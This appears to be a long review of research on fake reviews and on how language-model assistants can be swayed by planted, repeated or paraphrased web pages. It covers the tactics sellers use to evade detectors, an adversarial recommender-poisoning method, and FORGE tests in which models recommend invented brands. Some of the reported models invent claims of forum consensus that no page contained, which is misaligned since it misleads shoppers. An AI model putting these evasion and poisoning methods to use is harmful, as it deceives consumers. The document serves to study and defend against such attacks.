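Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, studied review manipulation using 2,931 American hotels that had reviews on both TripAdvisor and Expedia in 2011. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, while Expedia accepted reviews only from customers who had booked at least one night at the hotel through Expedia in the previous six months.

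Different people use the two sites, so simply comparing them would prove little. Mayzlin and her co-authors therefore asked whether the gap between the sites was larger for hotels that had more reason to cheat, or whose neighbours did. They expected small owners to cheat more, because a company with forty hotels risks the reputation of all of them when it fakes a review for one.

Hotels next to an independent hotel with a small owner had a higher share of one- and two-star reviews on TripAdvisor, relative to Expedia, than isolated hotels did. The difference was 4.7 percentage points, or about six extra bad reviews for a hotel with the average 120. By the same method, independent hotels with small owners had about seven more five-star reviews than would be expected of chain hotels with large owners.

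The result for attacks on neighbours is more convincing than the result for praise. The praise result might arise because TripAdvisor users like independent hotels more than Expedia users do, and the estimates for praise shrank by about half once the researchers accounted for hotel characteristics. It is much harder to see why TripAdvisor users would particularly dislike hotels whose neighbours have small owners, especially as guests usually can't tell who owns a hotel.

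The comparison measures only differences between kinds of hotel, so neither figure includes all the fake reviews. If every hotel on TripAdvisor had written ten fake reviews for itself, the comparison would miss them. The method also can't identify which reviews are fake.

For an average hotel, the seven extra five-star reviews would raise a 3.5-star average over 120 reviews by less than a tenth of a star. A hotel with ten reviews would gain far more from seven fakes. The same hotels averaged only 42 reviews on Expedia, which has the booking rule. Some of that gap comes from differences between the sites' audiences, but Mayzlin and colleagues count the loss of honest reviews as a drawback of verification.

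Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, asked similar questions about restaurants on Yelp. In one of their two approaches, they treated reviews caught by Yelp's filter as fake. These reviews were more common for restaurants with low ratings, independents, and restaurants with more close competitors. On its own, this pattern could just as easily reflect how the filter selects reviews as which restaurants fake them. The findings on independents and competition are more persuasive because the hotel results show the same links without using a filter.

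The low ratings fit less well with Amazon, where products whose sellers recruited reviewers were rated slightly higher than their rivals. Perhaps Amazon sellers buy reviews to stay near the top of a crowded page, while restaurants buy them to repair a damaged reputation. Earlier purchases could also have raised the Amazon ratings before data collection began.

### When a fake complaint helps its target

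The hotel study implies that some owners think fake criticism is worth writing, though it may not be in other markets. *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms* (Gu, Cao and Fang, 2026) examined 40,570 apps and 58 million reviews from China's App Store. Apple had filtered out about 10% of the reviews, and the researchers classified 86% of those as manipulated, using a language model among other methods.

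Doubling an app's fake five-star reviews was associated with an 11.1% better sales ranking within a week, or 82 places. Doubling its fake one-star reviews was also associated with a better ranking, by 9.2% or 68 places. The wording of fake complaints differs more from honest reviews than that of fake praise, which reads much like real praise. Gu and his co-authors suggest that readers therefore recognise fake complaints more easily, while the extra reviews still make the app more visible.

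That may be right, but popularity could produce the same pattern. An app that suddenly becomes popular gains downloads and becomes worth attacking, so its ranking and its number of fake complaints would rise together even if the complaints had no effect. The study also relies on Apple's filter to identify fakes, so it includes any real reviews the filter wrongly flagged and leaves out the fakes it missed.

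The timing resembles Amazon's. The ranking benefit turned negative after about a month, as Apple removed reviews, and the distortion could take six months to disappear. The effect was weaker for paid apps, presumably because buyers with money at stake read more carefully. If so, fake reviews help a free app more than they help a $300 purifier.

### How sellers responded to detection

Review fraud today differs from the copied reviews that Jindal and Liu found in 2008. The table pairs the signs that detectors use with practices that would defeat them. Researchers have seldom observed sellers changing a practice in response to a particular detector, so the order is partly reconstructed.

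| What a detector looks for | What sellers do instead | What it costs the seller |
|---|---|---|
| The same text in several reviews | Get a different text for each review | Very little |
| Reviews arriving in a burst | Ask recruits to wait before posting | A slower campaign |
| New accounts with no history | Recruit people who already review products | Finding and paying real customers |
| The same accounts reviewing the same products | Spread the work over more people | Finding still more customers |
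| Reviews without a purchase | Refund a real purchase | Production cost, tax and fees |

Some of the evasion is clearly deliberate. To avoid Amazon's detection algorithm, sellers in the Facebook groups told recruits to search for the product instead of giving them a link. They accepted only people with a history of reviews, and asked for long reviews with photographs. He et al. add that sellers typically asked recruits to wait ten days between buying the product and reviewing it.

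Recruits who wanted their refund quickly didn't always wait to post their reviews. Hiring real customers has this weakness because the seller wants an inconspicuous review, while the reviewer has paid for the purifier in advance and wants the money back. So timing can still help detect bought reviews even when every seller knows about the signal.

Suppliers of fake reviews try to control quality. *Towards Understanding and Detecting Fake Reviews in App Stores* (2019) identified 43 providers of fake app reviews. Some sold reviews in packages of, for example, 50. Others ran exchanges where reviewers could pick up requests, and reviewers whose work broke the provider's rules went unpaid or lost access. A free app has no purchase price to refund, so requiring reviewers to download it adds hardly any cost.

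Fake reviews may have gone from being shorter than genuine ones to being longer. On Yelp, reviews that the filter caught tended to be shorter than others. Reviews that Amazon deleted averaged 237 characters, against 199 for those it left up, and had nearly twice as many photographs. The two sites sell different things and use different filters, so the contrast doesn't prove that sellers adapted, but it is a good reason not to assume that a long review with photographs is genuine.

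Sellers find it harder to spread the work among reviewers who don't also review for other sellers. Reviewers interviewed for *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (2021) belonged to an average of six Facebook groups, and one belonged to 25. No single seller controls this overlap, which helps explain why the network detector worked on sellers who had already got around checks on text, account history and proof of purchase.

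Language models have since made reviews easier to write, but sellers still need people to buy the product. A recruit can buy the purifier and paste in a machine-written review, which would attach a genuine order to text the recruit didn't have to compose.

### Attackers that learn

Hooi and colleagues tested FRAUDAR against camouflage, but their simulated accounts followed a fixed plan. A real seller whose reviews keep disappearing will try something else. Suppose a site is choosing between two detectors. One catches 90% of fast campaigns and 10% of slow ones, and the other catches 60% of both. If all of last year's known campaigns were fast, the first detector will do much better in testing, but it will catch only 10% of campaigns once sellers slow down. A site that expects sellers to react should pick the second, which catches 60% either way.

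Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, built an attacker that adjusts in this way. It targets a recommender system, the software that decides which products a shop shows each customer. It adds fake customer profiles, each with ratings and written reviews, so that the system recommends a chosen product more often.

Their program has a part that creates the profiles and two parts that criticise them. One critic is a stand-in for the shop's recommender and measures how well the profiles promote the product. The other is a detector that learns to tell them from real customers. The program then revises the profiles to reduce

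$$\lambda L_{\text{promotion}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{detection}}$$

The first term is large when the profiles fail to promote the product, and the second is large when they look fake. $\lambda$ now sets the balance between the two terms, rather than standing for the profit margin as it did earlier. Both critics keep learning as the profiles change.

Yang and colleagues report that, on several real datasets, the profiles were more effective and harder to notice than those of earlier attacks. They had used GPT-2 in an earlier system, but its incoherent and inaccurate reviews exposed the profiles as fake. The attacker needs only part of the shop's data and no access to its recommender or detector.

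This is a problem for any detector whose behaviour an outsider can imitate, including most that rely on text and ratings. It is weaker evidence about JD.com's system, which also uses data on devices and internet addresses. Creating a fake customer in a dataset is free, but on Amazon each rating in the profile might require a purchase, and revision would not remove that cost.

### Which defences raised the cost

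A text filter mostly leads fraudsters to write better fake reviews. Requiring a purchase is more effective because it can raise a seller's cost of faking praise for its own $100 purifier from the few dollars a writer might charge to about $84. Faking a bad review of a rival's purifier would cost even more, about $110, because the seller would have to refund a recruit for the purchase, including tax and fees. The Facebook groups arranged only positive reviews, whereas TripAdvisor, which required no booking, showed signs of fake negative reviews aimed at neighbouring businesses.

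A purchase requirement protects only the sites that enforce it. Posting an article on a self-publishing platform or an answer on a forum requires no purchase, so a seller who finds Amazon reviews too expensive can write for the open web, which AI assistants also search.

Deleting bought reviews quickly could raise their cost further. If a site removes a share $d$ of them before shoppers see them, the number of extra sales needed to break even on each surviving review rises from $Q$ to $Q/(1-d)$. For the $60 purifier, removing half would raise that number from 3.4 to 6.8, and removing nine in ten would raise it to 34. If the site removes them after two months, the seller keeps most of the early sales. The March 2020 purge is the best field evidence for quick deletion, since sellers who lost their reviews at once saw their sales rankings worsen. It also gives reason for caution, because the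 published results don't show how many honest reviews Amazon deleted that month.

Closing recruitment groups has mostly moved the trade in reviews elsewhere. The groups that Facebook deleted in 2020 soon reappeared. *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* found over 100 groups, the largest with almost 200,000 members, and reported that Facebook took most of them down after an Amazon lawsuit. But 75% of the reviewers interviewed had first learned of the trade from targeted Facebook advertisements. Recruiters who advertise directly don't need public groups, and without those groups researchers lose the place where they could observe the trade.

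*Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, finds that review brokers have kept pace with detection by developing better ways to avoid it. Osborne recommends that social media companies block more search terms and check their advertisers, and that review sites ban offenders, warn shoppers and rank dishonestly promoted products lower in search results.

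Penalties work best on firms that have a lot to lose. When TripAdvisor found that an executive of an Irish hotel had solicited positive reviews, it put a warning on the hotel's page and removed reviews from other hotels in the group, so a large owner has good reason to fear being caught. The Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers were almost never well-known brands and typically offered about eight products, so a seller who loses one name may be able to start again under another.

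Amazon can demote a product in search results whatever the seller's name, but it apparently didn't demote the products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers in 2020. It had reported spending over $500 million to fight fraud and abuse the year before, but it earns a commission on every sale that a fake review produces. Osborne reports that Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews up. The investigation is still open, and the Bureau has made no finding against the company.

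## Controlled experiments: how language models weigh repeated and conflicting sources

If a seller praises its purifier on five websites and an assistant retrieves all five pages, the assistant's language model may treat them as five opinions or as one. To test this, most researchers invent the facts and the sources, because the model's prior knowledge of real brands would affect the results. They then change one feature of the evidence at a time.

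### A repeated post against a government record

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) 7,440 pairs of small tables. The tables in each pair disagreed about one fact, such as an invented person's nationality, and the models had to choose between the two answers. The tables appeared first without sources and then with invented ones: a government agency, a newspaper, a private individual, or a social media account such as @GrantedMortal7505.

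If the table supporting answer $A$ comes from a government agency and its rival comes from a social media account, the model's preference for the agency is

$$P(A \mid \text{tables with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{tables without sources})$$

The subtraction removes the effect of anything else that led the model to choose $A$. Each pair was also tested in both orders, since models often favour an option because of its position.

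All 13 models favoured facts with a source over facts without one. Eleven ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual, and the combined ranking put governments first and newspapers second. Newspapers with a higher circulation and accounts with more followers also ranked above less popular ones. The preference for accounts with more followers is a weakness because sellers can buy followers.

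The models' ranking of sources reversed when the lower-ranked source appeared twice. Schuster and colleagues gave 13 models a government table and two identical social media tables that contradicted it. When the two tables came from different accounts, the models' preference moved towards social media by an average of 34 percentage points, and all 13 favoured the social media answer. When one account posted the same table twice, the preference moved by 30 points, with the same result. When a single table carried the names of both accounts, the preference moved by only 6 points, and the models still favoured the government's answer. The shift came mainly from repeating the text, and adding a second account had little effect.

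Instructing models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model a little further, worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, to match the original model's answers even when one of the tables appeared twice. The training examples used newspapers and private individuals as sources, while the tests used governments and social media accounts.

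Together with a prompt about credibility, this cut the effect of repeating an unsourced fact that conflicted with a government one by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. When the competing source was a social media account, the repetition effect fell by 78.3%, and the preference for the government rose from 3.4 points to 9.1.

It remains unclear whether the trained model would still give weight to an independent second source. After training, it treated two tables from two accounts much more like one table with two names, which would be a mistake if the second account had checked the fact separately.

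### Copies, rewordings and separate outlets

A careful seller would reword the praise and spread it across several sites. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* tests these two tactics separately. Four models read short news reports containing 80 false claims about invented people and judged whether each claim was true. Without a report, they judged at most 1% of the claims to be true.

| Model | One report | Three copies, one outlet | Three copies, three outlets | Three wordings, three outlets | Three copies, three outlets, with a note that they share one source |
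|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 0% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 62% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 61% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

Llama accepted a copied claim only when the copies came from different outlets. Gemini Pro, the strongest of the four models, was less likely to accept a claim repeated in identical copies, but it accepted every claim that appeared in three different wordings, so a seller could get past it by paraphrasing.

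Gemini Pro accepted 64% of the claims based on a single report, but adding the note about a shared source made it reject all of them. It also rejected true claims that carried the same note. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the story. If it had correctly discounted the reports for sharing a source, it would have been about as confident as after a single report.

When the number of copies rose from three to ten, acceptance fell from 90% to 50% for phi4 and from 71% to 44% for Llama, but rose to 85% for Gemini Pro. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) also found large differences between models in a simulated social media feed. Only Gemma-3-4B showed a genuine illusory truth effect, in which people rate statements as truer if they have seen them before.

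An assistant can't treat repetition alone as a sign of fraud, because honest publishers often copy each other. In a sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019, a program linked 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the copies the researchers examined were agency stories, syndicated pieces or articles shared between papers with the same owner.

### Can one page outweigh several?

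Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested paraphrases of real web pages. The dataset, GroupQA, has 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 documents from Google searches. On 200 of the questions, Naphade gave each of four models up to ten documents that all opposed its initial answer. The documents were either different pages or GPT-4o paraphrases of a single page.

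| Model | Answers flipped by different pages | Answers flipped by paraphrases of one page |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

In every model, paraphrases flipped more answers than different pages did, though different pages flipped more when there were only one or two documents. Naphade concludes that the models treat repetition as if it were consensus.

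That may be right, but the comparison has weaknesses. An average question has fewer than five documents on each side, so the different pages may often have run out while the number of paraphrases kept rising to ten. This could produce the same crossover even if each extra paraphrase persuaded the model less than a new page would. With 200 questions, the gaps of six or seven points for Qwen and Llama, each taken alone, could also be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that several rewordings of one page can be about as persuasive as several different pages, which is still a serious problem for an assistant.

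Naphade also withheld web addresses and publication dates, so the models had no way to check where the text came from. A person would also find it hard to trace ten anonymous paragraphs, although a careful reader might notice the same examples repeated.

The models changed their answers less often when they started with one document on each side. In that case, different pages had more effect than paraphrases on Llama-3.1-70B, but paraphrases sometimes still had more effect on smaller models. One critical review among the search results may therefore protect a shopper somewhat, if the search engine ranks it high enough for the model to read it.

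### When repetition adds nothing

In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026) found hardly any benefit from repetition. They tested four models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on 1,900 questions about fictional events. Every document supported the right answer, so the experiment included no conflicting sources.

Llama-3.1-8B answered 72.6% of the questions correctly from one document, 72.1% from five copies of it and 71.6% from five paraphrases. With five documents from different genres, such as a news story, a blog post and an encyclopedia entry, it got 87.8% right.

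Ross and colleagues attribute the gain to diversity. It remained when none of the documents contained the answer's exact words, which rules out verbatim matches as the explanation. But some genres were much easier for the models to use. On a similar set of questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.6% from an encyclopedia entry alone and 61.9% from a social media post alone. Since the five-genre set always included an encyclopedia entry, much of the gain could come from that document. Gemma-3-12B did slightly better with just an encyclopedia entry (82.4%) than with all five genres (80.1%).

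These results are compatible with the others because the tasks were different. Ross and colleagues measured whether a model could find an answer that no document disputed. A second copy of a document doesn't make a difficult passage easier to understand, but it can affect which answer the model chooses when documents disagree. A seller's copies would therefore matter more when someone asks which purifier is best than when someone asks how many filters a purifier has.

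### Text without a speaker

The government experiment suggested that models respond more to text than to the number of people behind it. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested this on six open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, saw six lines endorsing the wrong answer it had considered most likely, and then answered again.

When the lines only stated the answer, with no speaker, the models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers. The share was 57.4% when the lines were attributed to six numbered people and 79.4% when they were attributed to a panel of experts. When the models were only asked to check their work, they abandoned 10.3%.

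Hu and Qu conclude that most of what looks like conformity to other people does not require other people. Their results support this. However, some of the 66.5% probably reflects instability rather than persuasion, because even when six lines stated the *correct* answer, the models abandoned 25.7% of the answers they had got right.

A further test on two of the models varied the number of lines. One statement without a speaker overturned 91.6% of correct answers, while six copies of it overturned only 74.7%. An endorsement from one named person overturned 51.3%, and endorsements from six differently named people overturned 62.7%. Repeating the statement without a speaker may not have helped because models treat a bare "The answer is B" like an answer key.

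How the text was framed mattered more than whether it was attributed to a person. Presenting the wrong answer as a retrieved reference overturned 80.4% of correct answers, about as many as the expert panel did, and presenting it as text from an unknown webpage overturned 74.8%. This is worrying for search assistants, which receive everything they read as retrieved material.

### Order, and the reasons a model gives

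A model's answer can also depend on which page comes first. In GroupQA, Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its initial answer when the supporting document came before the opposing one. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 models on 300 closely matched scenarios in which sources disagreed. Changing the order of the text shifted the answers of Qwen3.5-27B by 44 percentage points and those of InternVL3.5-14B by 39 in the opposite direction. The effect was 14 points for GPT-5.4 and almost zero for GPT-6 Sol.

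Asking the model what influenced its answer doesn't reliably reveal such effects. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document's removal would change its answer most, then removed each document in turn to check. The model named the right one on only 26% of 200 questions. Guessing would be right about one time in nine with the average number of documents, so the model did better than chance, but its answers are a poor basis for an audit. If a shopper asks why an assistant chose a purifier, the assistant may name a respected test site when a planted forum thread changed the recommendation.

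High confidence also doesn't mean an answer is right. When Hu and Qu's models switched to a wrong answer, they gave it an average probability of 92%.

### Do search systems favour machine-written pages?

The model can only weigh pages that the search system retrieves. A neural retriever turns the question and each page into lists of numbers, then ranks the pages by how well their numbers match the question's. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) gave 13 retrievers a mixture of human-written passages and machine-written versions with the same meaning, drawn from 14 datasets.

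Five of the retrievers were trained on passages that people had marked as relevant to a query. All five favoured the machine-written versions on every dataset, though often only slightly. On a large collection of web passages, one of them gave machine-written text 54% of the top five places, with higher places counting more. The largest share was 67%, for another retriever on a COVID-19 collection. Results were mixed for the other eight retrievers, some of which strongly favoured human text.

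Huang and colleagues trace the preference to the training examples. Passages that people had marked as relevant tended to be more predictable and to use slightly rarer words than the rest. Machine-written text shares these features, so a retriever can learn to score text higher for its style as well as its content. The two features alone explain very little, since their correlations with the retrievers' scores never exceeded 0.033 in size. Better evidence is that the preference weakened after balancing these features in the training data and after removing the corresponding component from the retriever's numbers.

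*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) also finds that training data affect which text a retriever favours. The retriever Contriever strongly favoured human text after training on a human-written collection, but favoured machine text after training on a machine-written version of it. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, however, Contriever became less favourable to human text after training on a different human-written collection, so human-written training data don't guarantee a preference for human text. As more of the web becomes machine-written, retrievers that learn from it could increasingly favour machine text.

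A seller who writes purifier reviews with a chatbot may therefore get a small advantage in some search systems. These tests provide little evidence of how large that advantage would be in a commercial search engine, which can also use links, site reputation and spam filters.

### Newer models can discount copies when someone identifies them

Most of the models discussed so far are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Shao and colleagues tested newer ones on the artificial reports described earlier, with three reports from each of two sources. They stated in the prompt which reports shared a source and how strongly those reports depended on each other.

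Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but three of 5,952 answers. They gave almost no extra weight to a report that copied or paraphrased an earlier one.

Cheaper models from the same companies did much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 treated three perfectly dependent reports as worth 2.9 independent ones, when they should have counted as one. GPT-6 Luna made the opposite mistake and often repeated the probability it had started with. Both ran without a reasoning step, so the gap may not be due to model size alone. The gap still matters to shoppers, because a company that answers millions of product questions has a strong reason to use a cheap, fast model.

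Shao and colleagues also replaced the exact figures with a verbal description of how dependent the reports were. Opus then gave three partly dependent reports a combined weight of 1.86, compared with the ideal 1.70. This is a small error for a model working from a rough description, and much better than counting all three reports in full.

Zhang and colleagues found that a model can recognise a useful fact about a source without using it. Qwen3.8-27B could identify the source with the better track record 99.5% of the time, but swapping the two sources' records changed none of its choices. The same swap reversed every choice by GPT-6 Sol.

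Changing whether reports came from independent evidence shifted choices by 70 points for GPT-5.4 and 55 for Claude Opus 4.7, but by less than one point for GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol may still be able to recognise dependence. It had to pick one of two answers, and if track record already decided the choice, independence could have little effect. But a model that relies so heavily on track record could be vulnerable to a planted post on a respected site.

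A medical example shows the same gap within a single model. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), GPT-5.5 recognised in all ten attempts that two reports came from the same clinical trial. But when it assessed the evidence document by document, it counted the later report as independent support in four out of five attempts. When the reports were grouped by study, it did so in none out of five. The samples are tiny, but an assistant researching a purifier could make the same mistake, recognising that two articles describe one laboratory test and still writing that "multiple tests" confirm the result.

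Labels can also mislead a model that pays attention to them. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed source changes how much weight models give to evidence, even when nothing verifies the claim. A seller can call its own site an independent testing laboratory, whereas the prompts in Shao and colleagues' experiment always correctly described which sources depended on others.

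### What carries over to product advice

The experiments with invented people are probably the best guide to how a model would treat an unknown purifier brand, because in both cases it has almost no information except the pages. Prior knowledge gives well-known brands some protection. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, phi4 accepted 90% of the false claims about invented people after seeing three copies, but only 24% of those that contradicted facts it had already learned. It also accepted only 20% of genuine changes after three copies. A model that behaves this way might resist a smear campaign against a famous purifier, but also ignore true reports that the maker has switched to a worse filter.

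The yes-or-no format probably matters less than it seems, because repetition also swayed a model that could express doubt. An assistant can say that the evidence is weak, and one test allowed for this by letting the models answer "unsure". After one report, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave that answer for 89% of the false claims. After three differently worded reports, it called all of them true.

The bigger difference is that product recommendations rarely contradict each other directly. If one page says an invented person is Spanish and another says Italian, at least one is probably wrong, but two purifiers can both be excellent. A planted page only has to get its product onto the shortlist, and there may be no unfavourable pages to set against five favourable ones. Pages about a little-known purifier may therefore resemble GroupQA's one-sided sets more than its balanced ones. But an assistant also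 has to compare the product with rivals that may have much better evidence behind them, and none of these experiments tested that comparison.

The results can't be reliably adjusted for model size. Naphade found that larger models moved less in response to evidence, but the fitted shift falls only from 18 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 12 points at 70 billion. But among three Qwen models, Hu and Qu found that the larger ones gave way more often. Naphade also found that step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference, though this is a weak guide to current assistants because the models had to answer before reasoning.

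The percentages in the older studies therefore shouldn't be read as error rates for an assistant running on Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol. These models can calculate almost perfectly how much weight to give sources that depend on each other, but a seller with five websites won't tell them that the sites have the same owner. An assistant can sometimes discover this by searching for the owners or comparing the pages' claims, but the models in these experiments couldn't do either.

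## Simulated campaigns: planted pages in product recommendation tests

Two studies from June 2026 started from real search results to test how language models compare a product promoted by planted pages with its rivals. Luo and Chen built FORGE, which replaces a real brand with an invented one on genuine web pages. Wen and colleagues built SafeGEO, which makes one page from the seller of a flawed product misleading.

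### Genuine praise for an invented brand

Luo and Chen chose 225 products and services in 15 categories, such as running shoes, skincare and restaurants in Shenzhen. In April 2026 they searched for each one in Chinese and saved the first ten usable pages. They replaced the main brand on the top three pages with an invented one, so a real phone review, for example, became a review of the "Lange phone". The ranking, the web addresses and the rest of the text stayed the same. Twelve models read the ten pages and had to recommend five products.

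The invented brand appeared in 42.7% of the answers, with rates ranging from 13.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 73.8% for Ministral 3, a small open-weight model. More capable models were not reliably safer: Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 40.4%, about three times Gemini 3 Flash's. In 99% of the answers that included the brand, it was on the numbered list of recommendations, so the models were recommending it rather than warning against it. When the models read the original pages instead, none of them produced an invented name in 275 tests.

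The 42.7% looks worse than it is because the models were asked for five names. After the swap, the ten pages had at most eight main brands, seven real and one invented. A model that picked five of those eight at random would name the invented one about 62% of the time. Pages often mention other brands too, so this is a rough baseline, but it suggests that the average model resisted a little. The invented brand was listed first in 24% of answers, which matters more to a shopper who buys the top recommendation.

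FORGE measures how much models rely on favourable pages about unfamiliar brands. It can't show whether models can distinguish a fake brand from a good new one, because it includes no real new brands.

Luo and Chen compared the name swap with two other ways of planting a product on the top three pages, using 75 of the products. The average fooled rate was 38% for the name swap, 25% when they added a short promotional paragraph to each page and left the real brands in place, and 78% when they replaced each page with an invented review article. Sellers can't edit other people's reviews, so the invented articles are closest to what a real seller would publish. The main results come from the name swap, so they probably understate how persuasive such articles are once a model reads them.

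The articles may have worked so well because they left no real brands on the page, or because they mentioned the invented brand much more often. Results also varied widely between models. GPT-5.4 never recommended the invented brand after reading the added paragraphs, but recommended it in 69% of tests with whole articles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it more often with the name swap (47%) than with the articles (24%). Luo and Chen think Sonnet may filter out synthetic writing. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the articles, so articles by a human copywriter might get Sonnet to recommend a brand more often.

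### How many pages it takes

Luo and Chen also varied the number and position of the planted pages, using six open-weight models and 45 digital products from the three categories with the lowest fooled rates. A single planted page at the top of the results gave a fooled rate of 27% for the two most susceptible models and 2% for the two most resistant. When the page was in any lower position, the average across the six models was only 1% to 4%, although two of them reached 11% and 13% when it was third.

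| Planted pages, counting from the top | Average fooled rate | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 2% and 27% |
| 2 | 25% | 7% and 49% |
| 3 | 36% | 16% and 64% |
| 5 | 50% | 27% and 78% |
| 10 | 78% | 44% and 100% |

A single planted page fooled the models 13% of the time on average when it was in first place, 2% in second and 4% in third. Planted pages in all three places fooled them 36% of the time, compared with the 19% expected if the separate effects simply added up. The combined effect was larger than the sum in each of the six models. A page that rarely fools a model by itself can therefore add a lot to the effect of a planted page at the top when the two agree.

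Part of this gain may arise because each name swap also removes a real brand from the page, so three planted pages leave the model with fewer rivals to recommend. A test that added planted pages without removing real ones would separate the two effects.

The top-ranked page is also the most likely to come from a site where anyone can publish. In Luo and Chen's sample, 52.4% of first-ranked pages were user-generated, compared with 25.3% of second-ranked and 23.6% of third-ranked pages. For 74% of the searches, at least one of the top three pages was user-generated. These figures are minimums because Luo and Chen counted unfamiliar sites as commercial. They also excluded video platforms, including Bilibili, which also hosts text articles. Tang and colleagues found most of the accounts in the paid network they studied on Bilibili.

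A seller who can post on a site can't necessarily reach the top of its search results. The first-ranked forum thread about air purifiers may have gathered readers and links for years, but FORGE gives the seller that position without requiring that history.

### Why a restaurant is easier to fake than a phone

The models recommended the invented brand in 81.7% of the dining tests, but in only 22.8% of the tests on phones and computers. Personal services and food supplements were both at about 60%. Home appliances, the closest category to an air purifier, averaged 30%. Neither Gemini 3 Flash nor GPT-5.4 recommended any invented appliance brands, while Ministral 3 recommended one for 73% of the products. The figures for individual models are rough because each model was tested on only 15 products per category.

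Luo and Chen attribute the differences to prior knowledge. The same few phone makers appear many times in a model's training data, so it can list five without relying on the pages. The training data contains much less about barbecue restaurants in Shenzhen, so the model relies more on the pages.

To test this, Luo and Chen asked the six open-weight models to recommend five brands of each product without giving them any pages. For each pair of models, they measured the Jaccard overlap between the two lists (the number of brands on both lists divided by the number on either), then averaged it over all pairs and products in each category. Categories with more overlap had lower fooled rates, with a correlation of −0.65 (−1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none). Statistically, overlap accounts for about 42% of the variation in fooled rates across the 15 categories.

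But overlap is an indirect measure of knowledge. Two people who know Shenzhen well could name different restaurants because the city has so many good ones. In the four models for which Luo and Chen compared the two measures, the number of different real brands on a category's pages predicted the fooled rate slightly better than the overlap between the model's own choices and those of the other models. Crowded markets may be easier to enter with a fake brand partly because models know each real brand less well, and partly because no small group of brands dominates the search results.

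A smaller test in English also fits the prior-knowledge explanation only in part. The order of the categories was the same, with average fooled rates of 43% for smartphones, 58% for skincare and 87% for restaurants in San Francisco. But Gemini 3 Flash recommended an invented phone or computer brand in 7% of the Chinese tests and 70% of the English ones. The rates for o4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro also rose by more than 50 points, so a low rate in one language doesn't guarantee a low rate in another. These models presumably know at least as much about phones in English as in Chinese. The English test had only ten products per category and used different pages, but increases this large suggest that the pages themselves matter a great deal.

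### Praise that no page contained

Some models added claims that appeared on none of the planted pages. In a test with three planted pages about an invented screen protector brand, Langyu, Claude Opus 4.7 told the user that technical forums often recommended the brand and that it had survived repeated drop tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro described it as a frequent first choice on review sites and user forums.

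Across the tests, when planted pages fooled an assistant, its answers used phrases suggesting that many other people approve of a product 1.5 to 11 times as often as answers that left the brand out. That count is based on a list of fourteen phrases and doesn't show whether the assistant invented each one or took it from a page. The screen-protector answers are better evidence because Luo and Chen compared them with the pages. If the same thing happens in ordinary use, a seller who plants three pages about a purifier may get a summary that describes far wider agreement, and a shopper would have to open every link to find out.

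### Does reasoning help?

Many models can write out some reasoning before they answer. Luo and Chen tested two such models on the same 225 products with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the fooled rate rose from 38.7% to 56.9% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 71.6% to 80.4% for GLM-4.6V-Flash.

Yet the models reasoned longest when they noticed the invented brand and rejected it. The median length of their reasoning in those cases was about 8,000 characters, compared with about 1,400 when they recommended the brand and 1,300 when the brand never came up.

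Both results can be true because the first compares the same model with and without reasoning, while the second compares answers that all involved reasoning. A model that answers without reasoning may rely on familiar brands. Brief reasoning can draw its attention to the new brand on the pages, and the model may need to reason for much longer to find grounds for leaving that brand out. But forcing a model to reason for longer wouldn't necessarily protect it. Doubts about a brand could be what makes the reasoning long, and the models that usually write the most may resist the planted pages better for other reasons.

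The size of the first effect is also uncertain because the two models' fooled rates with reasoning on differed between runs. In the main test they were 45.8% and 73.3%, which is 11 and 7 points lower than in the later run. Measured against the main test, the drop from switching reasoning off would be only about 7 and 2 points.

### A flawed product with a better sales page

An invented brand has no known faults for a model to find, but SafeGEO tests whether a model will recommend a product when the evidence it is given includes a reason not to. Wen and colleagues wrote 600 shopping requests, 100 for each of six types of product, including air purifiers, baby monitors and office chairs. Each request had firm requirements, such as a true HEPA filter, which traps very fine particles.

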